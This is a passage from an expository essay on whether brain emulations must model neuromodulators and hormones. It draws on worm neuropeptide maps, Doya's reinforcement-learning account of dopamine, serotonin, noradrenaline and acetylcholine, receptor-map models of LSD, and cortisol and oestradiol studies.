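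To test whether missing neuromodulators explained the mismatch, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. The mutation impairs the release of the contents of dense-core vesicles, which hold neuropeptides and some of the monoamines (the chemical family of dopamine and serotonin). A model that leaves out these signals should fit worms that largely lack them. It fit the mutants better than normal worms, but still poorly, so missing neuromodulators explain only part of the mismatch.

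Wrong connection strengths explain some more of the mismatch. When the team adjusted the strength and sign of every existing connection to fit the data, the model agreed better with the normal worms, but the agreement was still poor. The model's assumptions about timing may also be wrong. The worms were not entirely normal either. Randi and colleagues held them still during the recordings, and the strain, which carries several added genes, crawls at 0.03 millimetres per second or less, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms.

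Better constants can make a model much more realistic. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) takes its constants from recordings of the worm's neurons and produces activity much like the worm's own, including the apparently random switches between crawling forwards and backwards. However, it concentrates on a core group of neurons that direct movement, and its fitted constants may hide the fact that some chemistry is missing.

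Randi and colleagues also searched for pairs of neurons that communicate without synapses. They found 53 pairs that responded reliably in normal worms and reliably failed to respond in the mutants. The true number is probably higher, because a pair that also communicates through synapses would not show up, and many other pairs had too little data to pass the test. But each of the 53 is only a candidate, because the experiment measures one neuron's effect on another by every route, and in some cases the signal may have passed through a third neuron.

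The best individual example is the neuron RID, which has few, weak outgoing synapses. Activating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it does not contact directly, and these responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

These signals were also surprisingly fast. The 53 pairs responded about as quickly as other connected pairs, and some responses that depended on dense-core vesicles took less than a second. Modelling neuropeptides only as a slow drift in a neuron's constants would therefore be a mistake, at least in worms. Randi and colleagues suspect that larger brains may limit this kind of signalling. The diffusion formula supports this, since diffusing ten times as far takes a hundred times as long.

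### Maps of possible chemical links

Measuring responses pair by pair is slow, so other researchers have tried to infer from gene activity which neurons could signal to each other. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for the worm's monoamines. Only 18 neurons release them, but most of the others have receptors for at least one. About dopamine, they found that 82% of the neurons with receptors for it get no synapse from any neuron that releases it. Across all the monoamines, 96% of the possible links are between neurons with no direct connection.

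The neuropeptide network is much denser. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, counted a link from one neuron to another if:

- the first neuron has an active gene for a neuropeptide;
- the second has an active gene for a receptor that this neuropeptide switched on in laboratory tests, at a concentration of 500 nanomoles per litre or less;
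- fibres from the two neurons run in the same bundle, so that the neuropeptide would not have to travel far.

A network's density is its number of links, K, divided by the number possible among its N neurons, N² − N. With 302 neurons, 90,902 links are possible. The short-range neuropeptide network has a density of 0.34, or about 31,000 links, while the synaptic network has a density of 0.025, or about 2,300 links. Only 5% of the neuropeptide links join a pair of neurons that also has a synapse.

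A pair of neurons called CAN shows how much a map of synapses can miss. These neurons have no chemical synapses at all, so in a simple spiking network they would do nothing. In the neuropeptide network they have links to and from many others, and a worm dies if an experimenter destroys them. (This doesn't prove that the worm dies from a loss of signalling, since the CAN neurons may have other jobs.)

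Most of the 31,000 links are only possibilities. A neuron with an active neuropeptide gene may rarely release the neuropeptide, because dense-core vesicles generally need strong stimulation. Enzymes may break it down on the way, or too little may arrive to activate the receptor. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues inferred how far neuropeptides travel from where the genes are active, and say that measuring it requires sensors in living worms. Their map could also be missing links, because researchers don't yet know what activates many of the worm's receptors.

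Randi and colleagues found reliable responses in 6% of neuron pairs, by any route, whereas the neuropeptide map shows possible links between 34%. The experiment may have missed some neuropeptide effects, because half a second of stimulation may be too short to release much neuropeptide, and a neuropeptide can change how a neuron responds to its other inputs without changing its calcium. Still, an emulation that gave every possible link a real effect would probably include many that rarely matter.

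Researchers have since applied the method to other animals, with weaker evidence for each link. In *Dense and distributed neuropeptide network in the nerve net of Hydra vulgaris*, De La Cruz Rothenfusser, Yáñez-Guerra and colleagues (2026) studied a small freshwater relative of jellyfish. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues had laboratory tests of which neuropeptides bind to which receptors, but the Hydra team predicted this by computer. The team kept 433 of 2,745 possible pairs, a number that depends on the cut-off they chose.

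### Neuromodulators in mammals

Most and perhaps all neurons in the mouse cortex express genes for several neuropeptides and several neuropeptide receptors, according to Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues. Nobody can yet match this gene expression data to individual neurons in a wiring diagram, so there is no equivalent of the worm map for mammals.

In *Organization of neuropeptide systems in the human brain*, Ceballos, Farahani and colleagues (2026) mapped 38 neuropeptide receptors across 455 brain regions, using gene activity in tissue from six donors as a stand-in for the receptors themselves. They could check gene activity against brain scans for only two of the 38 receptors, both for opioids. The correlations were 0.74 and 0.52, so it is a useful but imperfect guide to those two.

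Ceballos and colleagues then compared the map with thousands of published brain-scanning studies. Receptors found mainly in the cortex tend to be in regions active during tasks involving attention, reading or recognising objects. Receptors found deeper in the brain tend to be in regions linked to reward, stress, eating and sleep. A correlation between two maps can't show that a neuropeptide affects attention.

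The map would also be of limited use for emulating a particular person. It averages over six people and gives one value per region, but an emulation would need one per neuron or neuron type. Neuropeptide levels also change with hunger, stress and alertness, and a single measurement after death can't capture those changes.

Better evidence that neuromodulators affect cognition in mammals comes from experiments that change them directly. For wakefulness, medicine also provides evidence. Orexin is a neuropeptide that keeps people awake, and doctors treat insomnia with drugs that block its receptors. People who have lost most of their orexin neurons develop narcolepsy and fall asleep during the day.

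In a 2008 study of attention, Herrero and colleagues had monkeys attend to one of two places on a screen. Neurons in the visual cortex fire more when the animal attends to the place they respond to. Applying acetylcholine to the neurons increased this effect, and blocking one class of acetylcholine receptor reduced it. The experimenters applied the drugs only to small patches of cortex, so a general change in the monkeys' alertness is unlikely to explain the results.

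Dopamine has a similar causal role in learning. If a rat already knows that one signal predicts sugar, it normally learns little about a second signal that appears alongside the first. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons just as the sugar arrived, and the rats then did learn about the second signal. These neurons may also release other transmitters, so the experiment doesn't show that dopamine itself was responsible.

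Dopamine can change a synapse indirectly. Certain patterns of activity can cause a long-lasting weakening of synapses from the cortex onto neurons in the striatum, and this weakening depends on D2 receptors even in neurons that respond to dopamine through D1 receptors. *Erasing "bad memories"*, a review of synaptic plasticity, attributes this to D2 receptors on a third type of cell, which releases acetylcholine. A learning rule based only on the activity of the two connected neurons would leave out this step, even if it also included the dopamine level at their synapse.

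## Whether a few global parameters can stand in for neuromodulation

Modelling each neuromodulator's release, diffusion and receptors takes a lot of data that nobody has for most brains. A much simpler option is to give each chemical one number for the whole brain and use that number to adjust a setting in every neuron or in the learning rule. The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Kenji Doya, a computational neuroscientist now at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology.

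### Doya's four parameters

In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, Doya (1999) noted that robots that learn from experience work only if an engineer sets a few constants for each task, usually by trial and error. Because no one sets these constants for animals, he reasoned that their brains must adjust them. Neuromodulators were an obvious candidate, because small groups of cells deep in the brain send them to almost every part of it. He published a fuller version of the argument in 2002.

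His framework is reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn from rewards. The learner is in some state s, such as a place in a maze, and keeps an estimate of the reward to expect from there on:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. When the learner receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it compares the outcome with its estimate:

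δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

This is the temporal-difference error, also called the reward prediction error. The learner then corrects the estimate by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α δ

In Doya's version δ also guides choice. The learner works out δ for each available action and picks action i with a probability given by the softmax rule:

P(aᵢ) = exp(β δᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β δⱼ)

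The parameter β, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the learner favours the better action. Doya assigned one chemical to each quantity:

| Chemical | Quantity | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error δ | Raises the estimate for the state just left |
| Serotonin | Discount factor γ | Gives distant rewards more weight |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature β | Makes choices less random |
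| Acetylcholine | Learning rate α | Makes new experience displace old experience faster |

Suppose a rat expects 2 units of reward from its present position, gets 1 and arrives at a place worth 3. With γ at 0.9, δ is 1 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.7. With γ at 0.5, δ is 0.5. If α is 0.1, the rat raises its estimate from 2 to 2.17 with the higher γ and to 2.05 with the lower one. If another action has a δ lower by 1, the rat picks the better action 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 5.

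The evidence is best for dopamine. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024), dopamine neurons fire more when a reward arrives earlier than expected. When it is late, they fire less at the time it was due and more when it comes. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) traces the calculation to a loop between dopamine neurons and neurons in the striatum. In the temporal difference formula, if the value V stays constant and no reward arrives, δ = (γ − 1)V, which is slightly negative. When the experimenters stimulated the striatal neurons with long trains of pulses, the dopamine response also settled at a negative level, and faster trains made it more negative.

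The link between serotonin and γ also has some support. OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from Doya's own textbook, describes work in several laboratories in which activating serotonin neurons with light made animals more willing to wait for a delayed reward, as a higher γ would.

### Uncertainty and gain

Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, propose a different pair of roles for acetylcholine and noradrenaline. In their account, acetylcholine represents expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of a cue, and noradrenaline represents unexpected uncertainty, the suspicion that the rules have changed. For example, knowing that a weather forecast is sometimes wrong is expected uncertainty. If the forecast suddenly starts being wrong most days, a person should suspect a change in the weather or the forecaster, which is unexpected uncertainty.

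In their model, an animal watches several coloured arrows, one of which usually points to where a target will appear. The experimenter sometimes switches the useful colour without warning. With both chemicals on a scale from 0 to 1, the animal should conclude that the rules have changed if

NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

where NE is noradrenaline and ACh is acetylcholine. If the cue fails 1% of the time, ACh settles near 0.01 and an NE level above 0.02 is enough. If it fails 30% of the time, NE has to exceed 0.375, because a single miss means little.

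The model reproduces results from older experiments. Animals normally respond faster to a target when a cue has pointed to it correctly. Nicotine, which activates some acetylcholine receptors, shrinks this advantage, and scopolamine, which blocks others, enlarges it. Rats on a drug that raises noradrenaline were quicker to learn that the useful cues in a maze had changed from spatial to visual, as were simulated rats with 10% extra noradrenaline. A 2016 drug study in people by Marshall and colleagues also linked noradrenaline to learning about unexpected changes (abstract in Neuroscience News' *Three Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty*).

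Models of gain are closer to what an emulation could use, since they change neurons instead of a learning rule. A common form is

output = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x − θ)))

where x is the input, θ is the threshold and g is the gain. A higher g makes the neuron respond more to inputs above threshold and less to inputs below it. For two actions, the softmax rule has exactly this shape, with β as the gain and the difference between the two δ values as the input. If noradrenaline raises the gain of neurons that compete to choose an action, it therefore also makes choice less random.

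But the level of noradrenaline may not be enough to set β. OIST describes one proposal in which brief bursts from the locus coeruleus, the main source of noradrenaline, favour the best-known action, and another in which sustained activity promotes trying other actions. A model that tracked only the average level would not distinguish these bursts from sustained activity. Dayan and Yu's account originally covered timescales of minutes or longer, and they had to extend it in *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts* to explain fast bursts in response to familiar stimuli.

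### One parameter, several chemicals

Researchers have since linked all four chemicals to the learning rate. Doya assigned it to acetylcholine. In the model in *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner*, the locus coeruleus sets it. Grossman and colleagues proposed in 2021 that serotonin neurons help set it by tracking recent prediction errors. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* (2025) found that methamphetamine, which releases both dopamine and noradrenaline, reduced how much people's learning rates rose after a surprise.

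The discount factor, γ, has the same problem. The 2025 circuit study found that the balance between the positive and negative parts of the dopamine response determines γ, so the dopamine circuit seems to have a discount factor of its own. A meta-analysis of drug studies in people, *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (2025), found that both chemicals increased the value of rewards that required time or effort. Boosting dopamine also improved learning from reward, while serotonin was linked to learning from punishment but not from reward.

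A small model is still possible. Each of the four parameters could depend on all four chemicals, which would take 16 coefficients instead of 4. But a measured serotonin level can't be used directly as γ.

Doya has changed his view of serotonin. Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki (2021), in *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations*, suggest that it evolved to represent the time and resources available, which could affect patience, learning rate, exploration and much else. They call this a conjecture and admit that many observations don't fit it.

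They also describe the serotonin system as "by no means uniform". Serotonin neurons that project to the orbitofrontal cortex and those that project to the central amygdala both responded positively to reward, but unpleasant events produced a negative response in the cortical group and a positive one in the amygdala group. In the Okinawa laboratory's waiting task, stimulating serotonin fibres in the orbitofrontal cortex made mice wait longer, stimulating them in the medial prefrontal cortex did so only when the timing of the reward was uncertain, and stimulating them in the nucleus accumbens had no effect. A single γ for the whole brain can't reproduce these differences between regions.

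### Different dopamine signals at the same time

Dopamine fitted the scheme best, but dopamine neurons differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained mice to associate four odours with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They estimated a discount factor for each of 50 dopamine neurons from its responses to the odours. The factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

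That spread is large. At the neurons' average discount factor, a reward 3.75 seconds away is worth 11% of an immediate one. It is worth 38% at one standard deviation above the average and 2% at one below.

The differences could be useful because two neurons together can distinguish a small reward soon from a large reward later, which a single neuron's response can't do. With discount factors of 0.77 and 0.35, the ratio of their responses is (0.77/0.35)ᵗ for a delay of t seconds, or about 1.6 at 0.6 seconds and 19 at 3.75 seconds. Doubling the reward doubles both responses and leaves the ratio unchanged. Masset and colleagues decoded the expected time of the reward from the recorded neurons in roughly this way.

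They also recorded 43 neurons in a second task, in which mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. A neuron's discount factor in one task correlated with its discount factor in the other (r = 0.45), so it seems to be partly a fixed property of the cell. A modeller could therefore give each neuron its own constant instead of recalculating γ for every task. But it isn't clear how the mice use this diversity, because the neurons' discount factors didn't correlate with how early the mice began licking, and two models that wired the neurons together differently explained the corridor recordings about equally well.

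*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports that dopamine signals in the rat striatum become faster, and reflect shorter reward time horizons, from the ventral to the dorsomedial to the dorsolateral part. Other dopamine neurons respond to novelty, threat or movement, according to *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*.

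Dopamine levels can also change at different times in neighbouring tissue. An earlier imaging study found waves of dopamine crossing the mouse striatum, in directions that depended on the task. Matityahu, Gilin and colleagues then found waves of acetylcholine (*Acetylcholine waves and dopamine release in the striatum*, 2023). In one set of three mice, these waves came every 5.2 seconds on average and lasted about 0.4 seconds, and about 80% of them travelled from the outer side towards the middle.

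Dopamine and acetylcholine interact. In brain slices, electrical stimulation released dopamine over about 500 micrometres, and blocking one class of acetylcholine receptor halved that distance. A burst of spikes in a single acetylcholine neuron triggered detectable dopamine release in 10 of 41 attempts with different cells. Dopamine release therefore depends on local acetylcholine as well as on the firing of dopamine neurons. Matityahu and colleagues suggest that this interaction produces the waves, but they showed this only in a mathematical model. Nobody has shown that an animal learns worse if its dopamine rises everywhere at once.

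A uniform dopamine signal might be enough if another signal is local. In *Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning in a computational model* (2025), dopamine is global, and a brief local pause in acetylcholine marks the part of the striatum that carried out the action, so only the synapses there change.

The locus coeruleus is less uniform than is often assumed. In 2017, Uematsu and colleagues found in rats that locus coeruleus neurons projecting to the amygdala promoted fear learning, while a largely separate group projecting to the medial prefrontal cortex promoted extinction. In 2018, Totah and colleagues recorded many locus coeruleus neurons at once in anaesthetised rats and found that most pairs did not fire in synchrony.

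Many locus coeruleus neurons also contain galanin, a neuropeptide. Neuropeptide release generally takes stronger stimulation, so the same neuron could release mostly noradrenaline when it fires slowly and both when it fires fast. Locus coeruleus axons may also release dopamine. *Distinct catecholaminergic pathways projecting to hippocampal CA1 transmit contrasting signals during navigation* treats them as one of two dopamine inputs to the hippocampus that carry contrasting signals. A single dopamine level can therefore combine different signals from different sources.

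### Two populations with opposite receptors

Global parameters are a problem even if a chemical has the same concentration everywhere, because neurons with different receptors can respond to it differently. In the striatum, dopamine increases the activity of neurons with D1 receptors and decreases that of neurons with D2 receptors, as *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning* describes.

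Suppose population A has D1 receptors and population B has D2 receptors, and both fire at 10 spikes per second without dopamine. Let c be the dopamine concentration on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the firing rate be

rate = 10 × (1 + R·c)

where R is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. At c = 0.8, A fires at 14 spikes per second and B at 6.

If the model has only one global gain, multiplying both rates by 1.4 gives the right rate for A but is off by 8 spikes per second for B, and multiplying them by 0.6 is off by the same amount for A. The gain with the smallest squared error is exactly 1, which is equivalent to assuming that dopamine has no effect.

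One concentration plus a fixed value of R for each population fits both. It also predicts, without any new fitting, that at c = 0.4 A should fire at 12 and B at 8. The map of R values may be large, but the modeller has to measure it only once, and only c changes from moment to moment.

This middle option fails if the concentration varies across space. If a dopamine wave has reached A but not B, so that c is 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B, the true rates are 14 and 9. A model that uses 0.8 for both still predicts 6 for B. Giving each region its own concentration fixes this, though how small the regions have to be depends on whether dopamine acts mainly at contacts or at a distance.

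### Receptor maps in whole-brain models

Researchers have used LSD, which activates the serotonin receptor 5-HT2A among others, to test the middle option in people. Preller and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states*, gave 24 healthy people LSD with and without ketanserin, which blocks this receptor. Ketanserin completely prevented both the subjective effects and the changes in brain scans, so the receptor is necessary for both.

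Deco, Cruzat and colleagues (2018), in *Whole-Brain Multimodal Neuroimaging Model Using Serotonin Receptor Maps Explains Non-linear Functional Effects*, then asked whether the location of the receptors could explain how LSD changes brain activity. Their model has 90 regions, each with an excitatory and an inhibitory population and with connections estimated from scans of nerve fibres. The receptor densities came from an atlas based on 210 other people. Region i has a gain of

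gᵢ = g₀ (1 + s·Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is its receptor density and s is a single number for the whole brain. The team worked in three steps:

1. With s at zero, they adjusted one overall connection strength until the model matched scans of people on a placebo.
2. They kept that strength and varied only s to match scans of the same people on LSD. The best value was about 0.2.
3. They replaced the receptor map with other maps and compared the fit.

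The measure of fit was how the pattern of correlations between regions changes over time. Two hundred random shufflings of the map fit significantly worse than the real one, as did the maps of three other serotonin receptors and of the protein that takes serotonin back up. A uniform map, which amounts to one global gain, fit worst.

This is direct evidence against a single global gain, and one extra number was enough to improve on it. However, the team tested the shuffled maps at the value of s that suited the real map, which gives the real map an advantage. The fit is also to one statistical summary of slow scanner signals from 90 large regions, so it is weak evidence about neurons. And the map of a different receptor, 5-HT1A, did nearly as well, according to the 2023 review *From neurotransmitters to networks*. That is a little worrying, because 5-HT1A receptors mostly inhibit neurons,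 while the model seems to have used their map to raise gain.

Later models used a different kind of receptor map or let serotonin levels vary. Burt and colleagues (2021), in *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD*, used the activity of the receptor's gene instead of scans of the receptor, and reproduced which cortical areas LSD affects most. In 2020, Kringelbach and colleagues modelled psilocybin, which acts on the same receptor, and let serotonin levels and neuronal activity influence each other. Freezing that feedback made the fit worse. This is a clamp test inside a model, and it suggests that even with a good receptor map, a model needs a concentration that follows the brain's activity.

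All these models describe the effects of strong drugs. LSD changes receptor activity far more than a normal fluctuation in serotonin does, so a map that explains LSD's effects may not predict smaller changes, such as a shift from patience to impatience.

### Same normal output, different response

In Deco and colleagues' model, the receptor map drops out of the equation when s is zero, as it is for the placebo scans. The real map, a shuffled map and a uniform map then give exactly the same model, so only scans taken under the drug can help show which map is right.

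The same thing can happen with any parameters that compensate for each other. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is its excitation minus its inhibition. One circuit has 20 units of excitation and 10 of inhibition, and another has 14 and 4, so both neurons fire at 10. A neuromodulator that halves inhibition raises the first to 15 and the second only to 12. Someone who fitted a model to normal activity could easily have chosen the wrong circuit.

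The same neuromodulator can affect similar circuits differently. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of the crustacean pyloric circuit and found that very different combinations of channels and synapses produced almost the same rhythm. Grashow, Brookings and Marder later connected pairs of living crab neurons through artificial synapses of adjustable strength. Serotonin made most of these small circuits burst faster, but it slowed some down.

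People's responses vary too. In the methamphetamine study, the drug's effect on learning rates depended on how well a person performed without it. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) found that, in mice, the responses of one group of dopamine neurons to visual stimuli before training helped to explain how each animal went on to learn.

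None of this is a serious obstacle for an emulation that only has to behave like a typical member of its species. An average receptor map should be good enough if the emulation's responses stay within the range of healthy animals. But averaging can go wrong. If half of all animals have a lot of channel X and little of channel Y, and the other half have the reverse, a model with middling amounts of both may behave like none of them. Copying a complete set of measurements from one animal would be safer.

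Doya's parameters alone would not be enough to meet even this standard. A program with the right α, β and γ might reproduce a rat's choices in a maze, but it would simulate only the choices. An emulation is built from neurons and has no β to set, so its builder still has to decide which neurons noradrenaline changes and by how much.

Reproducing conscious experience probably requires more accuracy, whichever theory of consciousness is correct. LSD changes experience profoundly by activating one type of receptor, without changing the wiring. When fitted to individual participants, the 2021 model captured some of the differences in brain response that accompanied differences in their altered states. An emulation with an average map might respond to serotonin differently from the person it emulates, and so have different experiences.

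Average maps are most likely to fail when the goal is to copy a particular person. Recording more of that person's ordinary brain activity would help only if the neuromodulators varied enough during the recording. A better approach would be to scan the person on and off a few drugs that act on known receptors, then reject every version of the model that doesn't respond to the drugs as the person did.

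## Hormones and the chemistry of the body

Hormones can change neurons in many of the same ways as neuromodulators, but most hormones come from glands outside the brain, so a brain scan would miss their source. Glands release hormones into the blood, which carries them to every organ. Which neurons respond to a hormone depends mainly on where its receptors are.

### Two routes into the neuron

Cortisol, from the adrenal glands above the kidneys, and oestradiol, mostly from the ovaries, are steroids. These small, fatty molecules easily cross cell membranes and the blood–brain barrier, the tightly sealed walls of the brain's blood vessels.

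On the slow route, the hormone binds to a receptor inside the cell, and together they switch genes on or off. Over hours, the cell makes more or less of certain proteins, including ion channels and transmitter receptors, and the change can outlast the hormone by days. On the fast route, the hormone alters signalling near the membrane within minutes, without involving genes. The review *Sex Hormones Regulate Cytoskeletal Proteins Involved in Brain Plasticity* describes oestradiol changing synapses by both routes.

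A spiking network would need a variable for gene activity to capture the slow effects of hormones, because a neuron's properties at noon may depend on the hormone level that morning.

### Cortisol and memory

Cortisol peaks soon after waking and is lowest late at night. It binds to two receptors inside cells, more tightly to the mineralocorticoid receptor (MR) than to the glucocorticoid receptor (GR). According to *Sleep, Cognition and Cortisol in Addison’s Disease*, cortisol occupies 90% of MRs but 10% of GRs at its evening low.

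Memory is often best at moderate cortisol levels and worse at very low or very high ones, which gives an inverted U on a graph. *High Cortisol and the Risk of Dementia and Alzheimer’s Disease* attributes this to the two receptors. Rising cortisol first fills the MRs, which help memory. Once these are full, more cortisol activates only GRs, which impair memory. In one mouse experiment cited in the review, blocking GRs in the prefrontal cortex prevented these hormones from harming working memory, but blocking MRs did not.

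The account is probably too simple. The review on Addison's disease holds that memory works best when both receptors are active. The stage of memory also matters. *Effects of stress hormones on the brain and cognition* reports that raised cortisol generally helps people consolidate new memories, and that cutting cortisol to very low levels with a drug impairs consolidation.

The published receptor figures also don't fit together. In the simplest model of binding, the share of receptors that a hormone occupies is

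C / (C + K)

where C is the hormone's concentration and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors. If cortisol fills 90% of MRs, C is 9 times K for that receptor. The dementia review puts the difference in affinity at 6 to 10 times, which would leave GRs 47% to 60% full instead of 10%. A modeller would have to resolve this before simulating either receptor.

### Same dose, different pulses

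The adrenal glands release cortisol in pulses, and the size of the pulses follows the daily rhythm. Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Ultradian rhythmicity of plasma cortisol is necessary for normal emotional and cognitive*, tested whether the pulses matter. They gave 15 healthy men a drug that blocks cortisol production and replaced the hormone at about 20 milligrams a day. Each man received it in three patterns, for five days each and in random order:

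- a pump delivered a pulse every three hours, with the largest pulses in the early morning;
- a pump delivered a continuous flow, fastest in the early morning and slowest at night;
- the man took tablets three times a day.

The continuous flow is close to a clamp test, because it removes the pulses but keeps the daily dose and rhythm. On the fifth day, the men did a working-memory task in which they compared each item with the one two or three places earlier. The team excluded two men who did badly even on the easy control versions.

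| Accuracy (13 men) | Pulses | Continuous flow | Tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two places back | 84.6% | 87.3% | 85.8% |
| Three places back | 86.0% | 79.4% | 80.5% |

On the harder version, the men scored 6.6 percentage points higher with pulses than with continuous flow, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 13.5. On the easier version they scored slightly lower with pulses. Averaged over both versions, the advantage of pulses is only about 2 points. The evidence that removing the pulses harms working memory is therefore weak.

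With pulses, the men were also 4.9 points less accurate at recognising negative facial expressions than with continuous flow, and their brains responded differently to sad faces. Their average mood did not differ. A second paper on the trial, *Glucocorticoid ultradian rhythmicity differentially regulates mood and resting state networks* (Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues, 2021), reported effects on morning fatigue and concentration, and on how mood varied over the day. The paper describes these analyses as exploratory. With so many outcomes and so few men, some of the differences may be due to chance.

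If the effect on working memory is real, the inverted U can't easily explain it, because near the peak a constant cortisol level should do better than pulses. Suppose performance is 100 − (C − 10)², where C is the cortisol level. A constant level of 10 gives a score of 100, but alternating between 5 and 15, which has the same average, gives 75. Timing might matter for another reason, such as cells responding to each pulse with a burst of gene activity. The fast route could also contribute. *Transcriptional and cell type profiles of cortical brain regions* found that the regions affected by losing the pulses have distinctive activity in genes linked to this route, though that is only a correlation between maps.

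The pulsed pump also resembles a replay test, because it followed a fixed schedule regardless of what happened to the men. They still performed well on the memory task, but the trial had no comparison group with natural cortisol.

### Oestradiol and hippocampal spines

Most excitatory synapses in the hippocampus are on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions from a neuron's branches. In female rats, spine density in CA1, one part of the hippocampus, varies by about 30% over the four- to five-day oestrous cycle, according to *Structural plasticity of the hippocampus in response to estrogens in female rodents*.

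*The estrous cycle modulates hippocampal spine dynamics, dendritic processing, and spatial coding* (Wolcott, Redman and colleagues, 2024) followed individual spines in living mice through an implanted glass periscope, imaging 21 stretches of dendrite in 6 mice every 12 hours. Spine density was 11.5% above average when oestradiol peaked and 12.4% below average after it fell, so there were about 27% more spines at the peak than at the trough.

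About half of the new spines disappeared as soon as oestradiol fell, but 36% were still there five days after forming. A wiring diagram of a female mouse's hippocampus would therefore depend on the day of the scan, and an emulation without the oestrous cycle would not keep gaining and losing these synapses.

The team also recorded place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular location. Their firing rates and the sharpness of their responses did not change over the cycle. But when a mouse left an environment and later returned, its place cells fired at their earlier locations again more reliably at the oestradiol peak than after oestradiol fell.

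Several hormones change over the cycle, so these results can't show that oestradiol is responsible. Beamish, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Estradiol-Dependent Memory and Hippocampal Spine Remodeling Require Proteasomal Protein Degradation*, tested oestradiol's effect directly. They removed the ovaries of female mice, let each mouse explore two identical objects, and then immediately infused oestradiol or a placebo into the brain. Two days later they replaced one object with a new one. Mice prefer novelty, so a mouse that remembers the old object spends more time with the new one.

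Only the mice that received oestradiol alone did this reliably (the groups had 9 to 11 mice each). Oestradiol had no such effect in mice that also received a drug to block protein breakdown in the hippocampus, though the same dose of the drug did not harm memory by itself. Because the infusions came after training, oestradiol can't have worked by making the mice pay more attention to the objects.

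In other mice, oestradiol increased spine density on certain branches within two hours, and the drug weakened or prevented many of the changes. But the hormone showed no overall effect on spine density across the whole upper tree of branches, which makes it less certain that new spines explain the better memory.

Even a correct rule for CA1 would not apply to the whole brain. *Stable Density and Dynamics of Dendritic Spines of Cortical Neurons* (Alexander, Barnes and colleagues, 2018) found no such change over the cycle in the touch area of the mouse cortex.

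In people, the natural menstrual cycle seems to make little difference to scores on cognitive tests. *Menstrual cycle effects on cognitive performance* (Jang, Zhang and Elfenbein, 2025) combined 102 articles with 3,943 participants and found no robust effect on attention, spatial ability, verbal ability or the other skills examined. *Cognition, The Menstrual Cycle, and Premenstrual Disorders* suggests that women might use different strategies at different times and still get the same scores. An emulation could probably hold oestradiol constant without changing these scores, but the findings don't show that it could leave the hormone out.

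Trials of hormone treatment don't settle that either. In 2003 Shumaker and colleagues reported on 4,532 women aged 65 or over. Of those who took oestrogens with a synthetic progestin, 40 developed probable dementia, compared with 21 on a placebo. The oestrogens came from horses and treatment began long after menopause, so the trial is a poor guide to what a younger woman's own oestradiol does.

### Inflammation and motivation

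Cytokines are proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other. Most are too large to cross the blood–brain barrier easily, but they can affect the brain through nerves, through cells in the vessel walls and at a few places where the barrier is leaky.

In 2010 Eisenberger and colleagues randomly assigned 39 volunteers to an injection of either a placebo or endotoxin, a piece of bacterial cell wall that raises cytokine levels without an infection. Two hours later, the volunteers lay in a brain scanner and saw cues that they might win money. In those who had received endotoxin, the cues produced less activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. They also became more depressed over the six hours of the study.

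Inflammation very likely causes the weaker response to reward, but endotoxin raises cortisol and several cytokines at once, so the experiment can't show which chemical is responsible. An emulation might not need that detail, because a single variable for the overall level of inflammation could be enough to reproduce the effect.

Longer exposure can have more serious effects. In 2001 Musselman and colleagues studied cancer patients taking high doses of the cytokine interferon alfa. Within 12 weeks, 9 of the 20 patients on a placebo developed symptoms of major depression, compared with 2 of 18 on an antidepressant. Every patient took interferon, so the trial can't show how much of the depression the drug caused.

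### The simulated body

Sandberg and Bostrom describe the body as a chemical environment that supplies nutrients, hormones, salts, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals. They estimate that it contains 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change in concentration over seconds or longer. Updating 2,500 concentrations once a second is trivial compared with the 86 trillion updates a second needed to update 86 billion neurons every millisecond.

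The count now looks far too low. By 2022 the Human Metabolome Database listed more than 200,000 compounds, though many are predicted or come from food and drugs. The database also leaves out most proteins, so it covers cortisol and oestradiol but not insulin, leptin or cytokines. Simulating even 100 times as many compounds would add little computation, but finding out what each one does to neurons would be much harder.

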